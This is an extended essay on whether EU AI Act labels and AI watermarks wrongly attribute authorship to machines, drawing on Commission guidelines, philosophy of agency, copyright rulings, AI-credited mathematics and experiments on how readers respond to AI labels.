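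The EU's voluntary "AI GENERATED" icon comes closest to what the critics fear, because its definition disregards prompting and so leaves out work that people such as Boucher regard as their own. Deployers can avoid this problem by using the plain "AI" icon.

#### Wording that counts against them

In point 94 of its Guidelines, the European Commission states that marking focuses on how content came about and on its artificial origin, "not on who created the content". This contradicts the first step of the objection almost word for word.

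The passage is about data protection and should not be read as a theory of authorship. The Commission wants to stop companies from using the marking duty as a pretext for collecting personal data. It says that marking and detection should not involve processing information about "the creator of the content", and that companies should promptly delete "any other personal data". The word "other" shows that the Commission regards information about the creator as personal data. Only human beings have personal data, so the creator in this passage must be a person, not the AI system. The Commission leaves that person out of the mark to protect their privacy.

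The Act's labelling duties all fall on people or organisations, which also suggests that it treats AI as a tool. So does the editorial exception for public-interest text. If the label were meant to record that a machine wrote the text, an editor's approval could not make it unnecessary, because approval doesn't change how the text was produced.

The exception does give readers a reason to trust some labelled text less. A label may mean that nobody checked the article and accepted responsibility for it, although some publishers will label reviewed articles voluntarily. A reader who distrusts the text for this reason is responding to a possible lack of checking and isn't denying a careful writer the credit she deserves.

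A similar distinction applies to the duty in Article 50(1) to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Suppose a customer asks an energy company why her bill has doubled. If a chatbot answers her directly, the chatbot's provider must ensure that she knows she is dealing with AI. If an employee asks the same software for a draft, checks it and sends it, the European Commission considers that the customer is dealing with the employee, so Article 50(1) requires no disclosure, even if the answer is identical. The employee must actually review and send the reply; merely being able to step in is not enough. The Commission therefore treats the software as a tool when a person uses it to answer, and as something the customer interacts with when it answers on its own.

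### AI agents and the people they act for

The European Commission requires more disclosure from AI agents than from chatbots. An AI agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts must reveal both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The Commission's reasons are that people need to know where a message comes from, and who delegated authority and is accountable for the consequences. The rule therefore points to a human even where critics might expect the law to credit machines most freely, since AI agents need little supervision.

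If the charity in the school meals case sets up an AI agent to ask 40 catering firms for their prices, each email should make clear that the sender is an AI agent acting for the charity. The same rule applies if the agent passes the job to other AI agents and one of them writes to a caterer. If the provider does not know in advance whether a person will read a message, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. At key steps, such as when it asks for approval or reports its results, the agent should also remind the charity that it is artificial.

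"Agent" here is close to a third meaning, from commercial law. An estate agent acts for a seller, and the seller is responsible for what the agent does within the authority given. AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot be agents in the full legal sense, but the Commission borrows the idea that someone is responsible for what a representative does. Treating software as an agent in this way directs responsibility towards a person, which is the opposite of what the critics fear.

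Text and images have no matching rule, and a mark in the charity's report does not identify the charity. This difference makes practical sense because a published report usually has a name on its cover, while a caterer who receives an unexpected email may have no idea who is asking.

However, the duty to name the person behind an AI agent has a weak basis, because it appears only in the Commission's non-binding Guidelines. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so a court could decide that the Commission added something lawmakers had left out.

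### Edwards's reply: provenance is not authorship

Edwards answers the critics that a watermark "is simply provenance data", meaning information about where something came from. She says it cannot prove who wrote a text, who directed the prompts or what that person intended. On her reading, Article 50(2) exists to alert people that a text may be artificially generated or manipulated, "not to say who wrote it". She adds that watermarks would be nearly useless if the law allowed them only on entirely AI-generated content.

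*Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note by the US law firm Holland & Hart, reaches the same conclusion for court filings, saying that watermarking could become "an audit tool, but not an authorship test". A judge who finds a mark might ask whether a lawyer followed the court's rules on disclosing AI, even if Claude had only polished the lawyer's own argument. The lawyer's records of how the firm used Claude would help to answer that question.

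Edwards compares a watermark to the registration of a car, which is a useful starting point in law even though the registered keeper may not have been driving at the time of an accident. The comparison fails when somebody wants to know who was responsible. British police can require the keeper to say who was driving, but a watermark leads back to Claude, and an editor cannot learn from Claude or Anthropic's detector who did the research.

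This reply defeats the claim that a watermark attributes a work to a machine. It is less help to a writer who fears for her reputation, and Edwards does not claim otherwise. She considers what other people assume from a watermark more a problem of social norms than a fault of Anthropic's. She advises anyone whose reputation could not survive a Claude watermark to avoid using Claude even for part of a text. That is sensible advice, but it concedes that a watermark can force an author to change how she works even though it proves nothing about authorship.

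She also worries about institutions expecting too much of the marks. Lawyers will cite removal tools to challenge watermarks as evidence, and consumer protection authorities may treat using such a tool as close to proof of guilt. Online platforms might one day presume that marked content is deceptive, or that unmarked content is, though she cites a UK parliamentary briefing that found no major platform filtering content by watermark. The European Commission rejects at least part of this reasoning in its guidance, which states that a mark or label should not influence a decision on whether content is illegal, because that depends only on the law governing that kind of content.

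Writers also lose control over the explanation. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) reports that disclosing AI use has become best practice in academic writing, but that the decision is "rapidly shifting away from the author". A scholar who writes her own disclosure can add that she used Claude to check her English, an explanation that a watermark cannot include. The article's heading for this development, "AI Tools Begin Disclosing Themselves", shows how easily a description of marking can present the tool as an agent.

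Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* supports the law on marking but warns that even an accurate watermark can do unfair damage. Until people agree on which uses of AI are a moral problem, they may take the mark as a sign that the human author did something wrong, which could put others off using AI where it is helpful.

### Fisher's case from the interests of readers

If a label is not about authorship, critics can fairly ask, as Boucher did, what purpose it serves for someone scrolling through a feed. In *Something AI Should Tell You* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*), the philosopher Sarah Fisher bases the case for labelling on people's interests in being able to recognise synthetic content. Some of these interests are epistemic, concerning knowledge and belief, and others are expressive, concerning communication between people. She concludes that social media platforms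 should enforce a duty to label, whereas Article 50 places its duty on deployers and does not cover platforms that only host content.

People's interest in knowing whether a picture is AI-generated does not depend on who its author is. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of the flood because light from the street produced the image. An AI-generated picture is not evidence of that kind, however carefully somebody directed it, and neither is a painting, even though a painting has a human author. Even if the critics are entirely right that every AI-generated picture is the work of the person who wrote the prompt, a resident deciding whether to leave her house still needs to know that the picture isn't a photograph.

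Readers of text have a weaker but real interest in knowing whether anyone checked the claims. Fluent, detailed prose used to be some sign that the writer had spent time on the subject. A chatbot can now produce it for someone who knows nothing about school meals, and can include a survey that never took place. The editorial exception fits this interest well, because readers need a warning less once an editor has checked the text and a publisher has accepted responsibility for it.

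Expressive interests are harder to separate from questions about authorship. If 300 residents write to their council to oppose closing a swimming pool, the councillors learn that 300 people care enough to write. If one resident had a chatbot write all 300 letters under invented names, the councillors would want to know. But if each letter came from a real resident who struggles with writing and used a chatbot to word a sincere complaint, the councillors would be wrong to discount the letters, and an "AI" label on each might lead them to do so. They care whether a person means what the letter conveys, and a label about how it was written is a poor guide to that.

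Readers' interests therefore strongly support labels on realistic images, moderately support labels on unreviewed public text, and give little support to a hidden mark in a letter that a chatbot only tidied up. They do not support a watermark in a private conversation, where the only reader already knows that the text came from a chatbot. Anthropic could answer that a user may copy a private chat into a public article. That is true, but it concerns practicality rather than the needs of the chat's reader.

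### What remains of the calculator comparison

People sometimes care whether a sum was done with a calculator or in the head. In England, GCSE mathematics has one paper without a calculator and two with one, because the examiners want to know what each pupil can do unaided. A customer checking a restaurant bill doesn't care how the waiter added it up. Whether the use of a tool matters depends on what the other person is trying to find out, which is the kind of question Fisher raises.

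A chatbot, unlike a calculator, can also introduce new claims. Anyone who multiplies 17 by 24 correctly gets 408, and the result can be checked in a few seconds. If the policy officer asks a chatbot to make a paragraph more persuasive, it may insert a claim that she never made and that a reader would need a day to check. Recital 12 of the Act draws a related distinction, treating the ability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems and excluding software that only follows rules written by people, such as a pocket calculator's. Padolsey is therefore wrong that difficulty is the only thing separating a chatbot from a calculator.

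The European Commission exempts spelling correction and even translation, in which the system composes every sentence, so Padolsey's example of the spellchecker doesn't count against the law. His description fits Anthropic's watermark better, because that watermark does mark translations.

The comparison holds up best for the school meals report. The officer collected the figures and worked out the argument, a colleague checked the final text, and the charity put its name on it. Readers have little more reason to ask which words Claude chose than to ask whether the officer used a calculator for the totals. Consistent with this, the law requires no visible label. But the text still carries the hidden mark, and a journalist with access to Anthropic's detector could find it without learning that anyone at the charity had checked the figures.

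## Who makes a work produced with AI

Critics such as Boucher argue that a generative model is not an agent, and that the person who uses it is therefore the maker of what it produces. They may still be right that the person is the maker even if no mark or label names the machine as the maker. Many philosophers would accept that the model is not an agent, but it does not follow that the person who uses it is the maker.

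### What philosophers require of an agent

The standard view in philosophy ties agency to intention. It owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). On this view, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. In Davidson's version, an action is intentional when the agent's own desires and beliefs both cause it and give a reason for it. In one of his examples, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Alerting the prowler is still something the man did, because he did it by flipping the switch on purpose. A timer that turned on the same light would also have alerted the prowler, but it would not have been acting.

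On this view, a generative model is an agent only if it has something like desires, beliefs and intentions. The fact that it works by calculating probabilities for the next token doesn't rule out intentions, just as the fact that a person's brain works by firing neurons doesn't rule out plans. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. By that standard, a chatbot that keeps to a word limit through ten revisions may have modest goals. Philosophers who think that intentions require consciousness would disagree.

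Other philosophers allow agency without a mind. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set three conditions for it in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). An agent must be able to interact with its environment, change its own state without an outside trigger, and change its operating rules through experience. A chatbot that waits for a prompt meets the first condition but arguably not the second. Software that runs overnight, follows the news and keeps notes that alter what it does next may meet all three. The same model can therefore be part of an agent in one product but not in another.

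Being an agent in this broader sense does not entitle a system to credit. Floridi and Sanders thought that an artificial agent could be the source of a harm, and that people could correct it or switch it off, but that only humans could be responsible in the full sense. Someone can therefore call Claude an agent in their sense and still give the policy officer all the credit for her report on school meals.

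Pennock (2026) also ties authorship to responsibility in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review of tools that can carry out research independently. Pennock argues that such tools cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. The scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what the tools did and answer questions about the work. Levy (2024), in *AI Authorship*, argues instead that authorship does not require responsibility.

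A publishing rule of the ACM, a large association of computer scientists, gives Levy's position some support. According to *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the mathematics blog Silicon Reckoner, the ACM lets its journals list a co-author who died before publication and so can no longer answer for the work. But the rule is a poor precedent for software, which could never answer for its work, because the co-author could have done so while working on the paper and the ACM asks her estate for permission.

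### Directing a work without making it

Even if the critics are right that a generative model is not an agent, the user is not necessarily the author of its output, because a thing can have a striking form without having an author. For example, someone who finds a piece of driftwood that the sea has shaped like a horse did not carve it, even though nobody else did either.

Commissioned art shows that a person can direct a work in detail without becoming its maker. In 1485 the prior of a Florentine foundling hospital ordered an *Adoration of the Magi* from the painter Domenico Ghirlandaio. The contract, which the art historian Michael Baxandall discusses in *Painting and Experience in Fifteenth-Century Italy* (1972), required Ghirlandaio to follow a drawing and to use ultramarine worth about four florins an ounce. Few users of an image generator give such specific instructions about colour.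 Art historians still call the picture a Ghirlandaio because he decided how the faces, hands and folds of cloth would look.

The user of an image generator is often in the prior's position. She picks the subject, lists some features and accepts or rejects the result. One difference is that Ghirlandaio was a person with his own claim to credit, while an image generator, on the critics' view, is not. But removing the painter from the comparison leaves his decisions without an author rather than making them the prior's, so the critics need some further reason to credit the equivalent decisions to the user.

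The blog garethsprice gives an example from ghostwriting, the tennis player Andre Agassi's memoir *Open*. J.R. Moehringer wrote every word of it and turned down a co-author credit. Agassi's name is on the cover, and nobody calls him a fraud. But the convention that put his name there evidently did not settle who had written the book. When Agassi accepted praise for it on television, Moehringer shouted at the screen for Agassi to name him.

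Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, applied a stricter standard to the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg, telling him that he had not written his autobiography himself because he had used AI. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, replies that an author is the person who can answer for a text and need not be its sole origin. Bjerre's test is whether the writer can still understand, evaluate and redirect the work. The policy officer would pass that test even if Claude had rewritten every sentence, provided she could defend each claim.

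Answerability is a good test of who should take the blame for a work, but it counts too many people as its makers. A newspaper editor can understand, evaluate and redirect a reporter's article, and she answers for it in court, but she did not write it.

An editor's letter in Scientific American's *The ghost in the machine* (2026) divides the credit differently. The editor thought aloud, and an AI system transcribed the words and assembled them into a letter. "It provided the form; I provided the soul," the editor wrote. "Who made this?" is therefore several questions, because one person may have had the ideas, another person or an AI system may have chosen the wording, and a third party may have decided to publish.

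### Authorship in copyright law

Copyright law has to give a single answer about who made a work, and that answer depends mainly on the work's form. The law protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so another charity may repeat the policy officer's argument in its own words.

#### The European test

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that copyright protects a text if it is "the author's own intellectual creation". The case was about a Danish media-monitoring company that stored and printed eleven-word extracts from newspapers. Single words do not qualify, but an author can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them, and the Court thought that even eleven words might be enough.

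In *Painer* (2011) the Court applied the test to a portrait photograph of a schoolgirl, Natascha Kampusch, which newspapers had published after her kidnapping. A portrait photographer can make "free and creative choices" about the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle when she takes the picture, and the developing technique or software afterwards. Through these choices she gives the picture her personal touch.

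Hard work cannot replace such choices. In *Football Dataco* (2012), a case about databases of football fixtures, the Court held that significant labour and skill do not justify copyright protection unless they express originality. The policy officer's two weeks of collecting figures would therefore not make her the author of sentences that Claude wrote. The philosopher John Locke based property on the labour that people mix with things, which might give her a stronger claim. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a paper by the legal scholar So Yeon Kim that uses Locke's ideas to defend human authorship in US copyright law.

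#### Photographs and prompts in the United States

The best precedent for the tool view is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1884. A lithographic company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph has no author because it mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of the camera. The Court disagreed, because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and brought out the expression he wanted.

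So using a machine does not exclude authorship. But the Court relied on particular decisions visible in the finished picture, and it left open whether an ordinary snapshot would qualify. Users of generative AI who cite Sarony have to show that their own decisions shaped the result in a similar way.

In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone give users too little control over the output to make them its authors. One of its examples was a prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt left the cat's breed, colouring and pose to the system, and the image showed a human hand holding the newspaper, which the prompt had not requested. The Office also found repeatedly rewriting a prompt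 insufficient, comparing it to rolling the dice again, which produces more results to choose from without giving the user more control over any of them.

The Office did allow for human authorship. If a user uploads her own drawing and it remains visible in the output, she is the author of that part. She can also gain copyright by creatively arranging or modifying AI output. At about the same time, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because of the human selection and arrangement in it. A user had built up the image by regenerating one area after another.

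US law on commissions supports the same conclusion. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled on the authorship of a sculpture of a homeless family. A Washington charity had commissioned it from the artist James Earl Reid and had supplied the idea and many suggestions. The Court wrote that the author is generally the person who turns an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. It held that Reid was not the charity's employee, so the charity was not the author on that basis, but it left open whether the two were joint authors.

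#### *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and later rulings

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that US copyright requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court did not consider this because he had not raised it in time. The ruling therefore establishes that the machine is not an author but leaves open whether its user is one.

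Courts have disagreed about whether the user of an AI system is the author of its output. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court treated the user of an image generator as the author of a portrait because of the way he had chosen and refined his prompts and settings. In February 2026 the Munich Local Court refused copyright protection to three logos that a claimant had made by prompting an AI system. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work without a human author is whoever made the necessary arrangements for it. The Act gives that person the rights without requiring any finding that they were creative.

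Eshaghi (2026) points out in *Regulating inputs, underestimating outcomes* that the AI Act does not address who makes a work produced with AI. Eshaghi proposes treating unpredictable output as "indirect human creativity" and protecting it with a right like the one that rewards investment in databases. This right would go to people along the chain of development according to what each had caused, so the user might have to share it with the company that developed the model.

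A ruling that Eshaghi discusses shows why shared credit is plausible. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), the Munich Regional Court largely upheld a claim that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics, which its models had memorised and reproduced in their answers. The court held the company responsible, not the users who had typed the prompts, though the judgment is not final. By contrast, courts do not hold typewriter makers liable for what people type. A user who claims sole credit for good output because the chatbot is only her tool could not easily rely on that ruling to avoid responsibility when the output reproduces someone else's song.

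### Why a mark says little about copyright

The AI Act's duty to mark content starts where a system does more than standard editing. That seems to be the point where human creativity ends, in which case the marks would conveniently identify works with no human author. Wolters Kluwer's *Can copyright law benefit from the marking requirement of the AI Act?* tests this idea with two examples.

In the first, someone uses AI to turn day into night in a photograph. The photographer's choices survive, so the edit alone is unlikely to cost the picture its copyright, but it changes what the picture appears to show and may require a mark. The second example is a faithful AI translation. It may need no mark because the meaning has not changed, although the person who requested it may have added nothing creative. (If she wrote the original, her copyright in the original still lets her object when others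 copy the translation.)

The two tests differ because marking is meant to prevent deception, while copyright is meant to reward creativity, including fiction. Wolters Kluwer concludes that a mark may raise doubts about a false copyright claim and so deter some people from making one, but could equally harm someone with a valid claim.

The European Commission lists intellectual property among the rights that transparency should help to uphold, but its Guidelines make clear that labelling a deep fake does not affect whether it can qualify for copyright. A designer who has to put an "AI" icon on her advertisement can still sue a competitor who copies it, if her own creative choices are visible in the result.

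### Four ways to produce a report

The policy officer's charity could use AI for its school meals report in four ways. In the table, "chose" means only that a person or system settled the matter, not that software has intentions.

| How the report comes about | Who chose the ideas? | Who chose the wording? | Who decided to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer writes it and Claude corrects the spelling | The officer | The officer | The charity |
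| The officer and Claude exchange drafts forty times | Mostly the officer | Both, in different passages | The charity |
| The officer types one line and accepts the result | The officer chose the subject, Claude most of the rest | Claude | The charity |
| An AI agent picks a subject, writes and posts the text on the charity's website | The AI agent, within the charity's instructions | The AI agent | The AI agent, with the charity's standing permission |

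**Proofreading.** The officer made the report by every test above, since she had the ideas and chose almost every word. The tool view is plainly right here, and Article 50 is consistent with it because it requires neither a mark nor a label.

Suppose the officer and Claude exchange many drafts, and Claude suggests comparing the town with Finland, where all pupils get free school meals. She checks the facts, rewrites the paragraph and drops two weaker suggestions. Choosing among suggestions is real work, and *Painer* counts choices made after a photograph is taken towards authorship, but the idea for the comparison did not come from her.

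After forty rounds of working with an AI, a writer may not remember which ideas were hers. Legal Theory Blog's *Koempel on AI, Authorship and Attribution* (2026) summarises a paper on music by Florian Koempel, who thinks the hard question about AI-assisted works is which part the human created when AI was used repeatedly during the process. Writers, publishers, AI companies and platforms may each know part of the answer, but perhaps none of them knows all of it.

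*Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes a similar puzzle. A researcher writes a paper with a student by email, and they seem to contribute equally. The researcher then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its answers. The student should come off the list of authors, but the post calls it "strange" to list the researcher as the only author, because no person is left to credit for half of the paper's contributions.

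The officer enters a one-line prompt asking for "800 words on why every child should get free school meals". She has chosen the subject and the conclusion, and the system supplies the reasons, the order and the sentences. If the text had a hundred places where two wordings would do equally well, her prompt would fit 2¹⁰⁰ different reports, more than a million trillion trillion. A photographer sees and frames a tree even though she doesn't control every leaf, whereas the officer sees nothing of the report before it appears. She resembles the prior more than the painter, although the prior had at least approved a drawing.

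If she afterwards checks every claim, throws out half the reasons and rebuilds the rest around her own figures, the third case becomes the second. If she only checks the facts and the charity takes editorial responsibility, the report needs no visible label, but she is its editor and hardly its writer.

**An AI agent that publishes by itself.** The charity sets up an AI agent to post something useful about food policy every week. One week it publishes an article on milk subsidies that nobody at the charity has thought about or read. This software comes closest to meeting Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Computational Complexity names the builder as the author in an imagined mathematical case, where a system reads papers and occasionally writes its own without any prompt.

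That answer works for blame but badly for credit. The charity is the deployer, so it is responsible for using the system and for the output, and it must label the article because nobody reviewed it. But a dog's owner may have to pay when her dog bites a postman, even though she did not bite him. Similarly, if the milk article turned out to be brilliant, the charity's director could hardly accept a prize for its insights, so in this case a label saying that AI generated the article doesn't deny anyone credit they deserve.

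The claim that a person made the work and the system was only a tool is therefore true in the first case, partly true in the second, doubtful in the third and false in the fourth. Boucher's point that a human is nearly always involved somewhere holds in all four, but a person can be involved in producing a work without being its maker.

### Credit for mathematics produced with AI

In mathematics, AI systems now supply ideas as well as wording. The share of new papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

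Many mathematicians want to keep authorship human. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, bases its recommendations on shared values, including that every result has identifiable authors, who get the credit for finding it and must answer for any mistakes. An author must therefore be able to accept both credit and responsibility. Silicon Reckoner defends the declaration's insistence on human authors as a political position about how mathematicians should organise their work, not as a consequence of what the word "author" means.

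OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question from 1946 about points in a plane, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told the blog Computational Complexity that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that people should not single out those who had prompted the model and checked the proof. The blog agreed and compared the paper to the one that confirmed the Higgs boson. The Higgs paper has "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line but lists nearly three thousand people at the end, while OpenAI's paper lists no individuals. One reader pointed out that an AI system had written even the prompt, so the credit might have to go to whoever prompted that system.

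When OpenAI later presented ten more results, it explained its authorship policy in a statement that Silicon Reckoner reproduces. The company wrote that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI "would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". OpenAI's staff had prepared the manuscripts, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. One of the Leiden Declaration's authors called this position "extremely political" because it accepts all of the responsibility and none of the credit.

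Boucher and Padolsey object to labels when a machine seems to get credit for a person's work. In its policy, OpenAI objects to the opposite, a person getting credit for a machine's work. Both appeal to accuracy, and each can be right about different works. But OpenAI sells the system it is praising, so it has a commercial reason to present the proofs as the system's own.

Journals may not accept the company's solution. The ACM requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution, and it does not allow collective authorship. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on good practice and rules out AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that in February 2026 four physicists got around such rules by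 listing Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. Such a listing does not show that the person named did any of the physics.

Anthropic goes further and lists Claude as an author. In August 2026 the company published a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, with links to "Claude's paper" and a note that Claude had revised it (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote that Claude had been surprised by the finding and had needed "some encouraging prompts". No provision of the AI Act describes a machine in such personal terms, so critics who dislike hearing AI described as an agent have more reason to object to the companies' announcements than to Article 50.

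Anthropic's practice varies, however. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that when the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he had found the proof "working with Claude". That wording makes Alpöge the discoverer and Claude something between a tool and a colleague. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as adding that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof fills 17 million lines of computer-checked code, which no one has read in full. Alpöge can answer for it only in a limited sense, because its correctness rests on the checking software and not on his understanding of every step.

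Computational Complexity suggests basing authorship on whether the model has been released. While a model is internal, the company that built it deserves the authorship. Once anyone can use it, the model becomes a tool, and a researcher who solves a problem with it, even with a single prompt, is the author and need only disclose its role. This rule would be easy to apply, but it doesn't reflect how much the researcher contributed, since the same prompt could produce the same proof the day before the release and the day after. The rule settles who may sign a paper, much as publishing convention put Agassi's name on *Open*.

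Students have more at stake in these conventions than the companies do. When undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest to solve open problems with AI, thousands of people signed a letter against it. One of their worries was that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. The organisers and some of the signatories later agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead.

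Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would prefer their profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first. They write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. They propose that universities judge mathematicians more by talks, discussions and oral examinations, where candidates can show that they understand a proof regardless of who or what found it.

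## What readers conclude from an AI label

The critics' argument also depends on readers, because a label takes credit from the policy officer only if people who see it think less of what she did. Most experiments on AI labels have instead measured whether people believe the labelled content. A reader may doubt a figure in the school meals report and still regard the officer as the report's author. Another may believe every figure but assume that Claude did all the work, and only this second reaction would support the objection.

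Labels might also lead people to trust unlabelled content too much. This would matter for public information, but it would take no credit away from the officer.

### Describing AI as a tool or as an agent

An auction prompted the experiment closest to the critics' claim. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500. The Paris art collective Obvious had produced the portrait with a machine-learning algorithm, and Christie's had advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". Obvious received all the money, although it had apparently reused code by a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat.

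Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave participants one of two stories about similar works, in which either a human artist used AI as a tool or the AI was an artist that acted independently. Participants then rated how responsible the AI system and several people were for the work. They also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people: the artist, the curator who selected the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work had trained it.

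People who read the agent story gave the artist less responsibility and less money, gave the technologist more of both, and held the AI system more responsible. The researchers published test statistics but no standardised effect sizes. Those statistics imply about 320 participants and, if the two groups were equal in size, moderate drops of roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the artist's responsibility and 0.6 in the artist's money. In both groups the artist still came first among the people, ahead of the curator.

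The critics are therefore right that word choice can affect who gets credit. But much of the credit the artist lost went to another person, the technologist. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship and generative AI, says the public "automatically" transfers credit in this way. That overstates the finding, which was an average shift, and the artist still ranked first.

The agent story also combined humanlike language with a description of an AI that made more of the decisions. If the AI really did more, giving the artist less credit could be correct. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and judged only one kind of art. There seems to be no direct replication. Above all, a story about an AI artist suggests that the AI is an agent far more strongly than a label that contains only the letters "AI".

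### Credit for someone who used a chatbot

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in four countries about a fictional blogger called Robin. Depending on the version, Robin wrote a post without AI, or had it written by a standard chatbot or by a model trained on Robin's earlier writing. In every version, Robin skimmed the post and published it. Participants who read that the post was useful rated Robin's credit from 0 to 100.

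| Country | Credit lost with a standard chatbot, compared with no AI | Credit lost with a personalised model, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points | 4.2 points (not significant) |
| United States | 24.7 points | 7.2 points (not significant) |
| China | 11.8 points | 6.7 points (not significant) |

A programming error spoiled the no-AI comparison in Singapore, but participants there also gave Robin more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

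Other participants read that the post contained harmful disinformation. Using AI did not reduce Robin's blame in any of the three countries where a comparison was made, and British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using it. They evidently did not think responsibility had shifted from Robin to the AI.

These results confirm that people give less credit for work done with a standard chatbot. They do not show that the loss of credit is unfair, because Robin did do less. One American participant wrote that "little thought or skill" had come from Robin, which is a reasonable description of somebody who skims a chatbot's post and publishes it, but not of the policy officer, who did her own research first.

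The result for the personalised model supports the critics more. Participants restored most of the credit when they knew that the output drew on Robin's earlier work. A plain label gives readers no such information about the officer's research, so they may judge her as participants judged Robin when Robin used the standard chatbot.

Human help can reduce an author's credit too. *What Makes Creation Human?* describes an experiment in which people attributed less authorship and responsibility to a person the more outside help that person had, and the decline did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a human or an AI. Readers who give the officer less credit may therefore be responding as they would if a ghostwriter had helped, without any view on whether Claude is an agent.

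*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper on accountability, cites research in which people assigned credit based on what kind of contribution the AI made, how much it contributed, and how much initiative it took. A basic "AI" icon shows none of these. The paper adds that even a complete record of the collaboration could not settle whether someone should lose professional credit, because that depends on the profession's norms.

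Creators can also get less credit for AI-assisted work that carries no label. In *Generative AI in creative education*, evaluators gave students who used AI lower marks for authorship than students who did not. The study could not establish that AI caused the difference, which might reflect the students' earlier habits or the type of work they made. Alternatively, AI-generated features may have made the students' own decisions harder to see.

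### Belief in labelled content

There is much more evidence about belief. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans rated either the accuracy of 16 news headlines, half of them true, or their own willingness to share them. ChatGPT had written some of the headlines and people had written the others.

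An "AI-generated" label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had similar effects on true and false headlines. It also lowered ratings for headlines that people had written, so participants were reacting to the label and not to flaws in ChatGPT's writing.

A larger and more representative test gave a similar result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label reduced perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also reduced readers' interest in the policy but did not significantly change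 their support for it. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated arguments about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. People may therefore rate a text as slightly less accurate and still be persuaded by it.

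Labels can also affect judgements of quality. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, cites an experiment in which 565 people found identical paintings less likeable, beautiful, novel and meaningful when researchers presented them as AI-generated.

*When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of AI in journalism and found no consistent credibility penalty for news attributed to AI. Most studies that compared it with news attributed to journalists found no difference in credibility, or one that depended on the topic, the outlet or the reader. Only ten of the 47 studies dealt with disclosure, and some of those did not test a label on a news story. One, for example, varied who supplied a fact-check.

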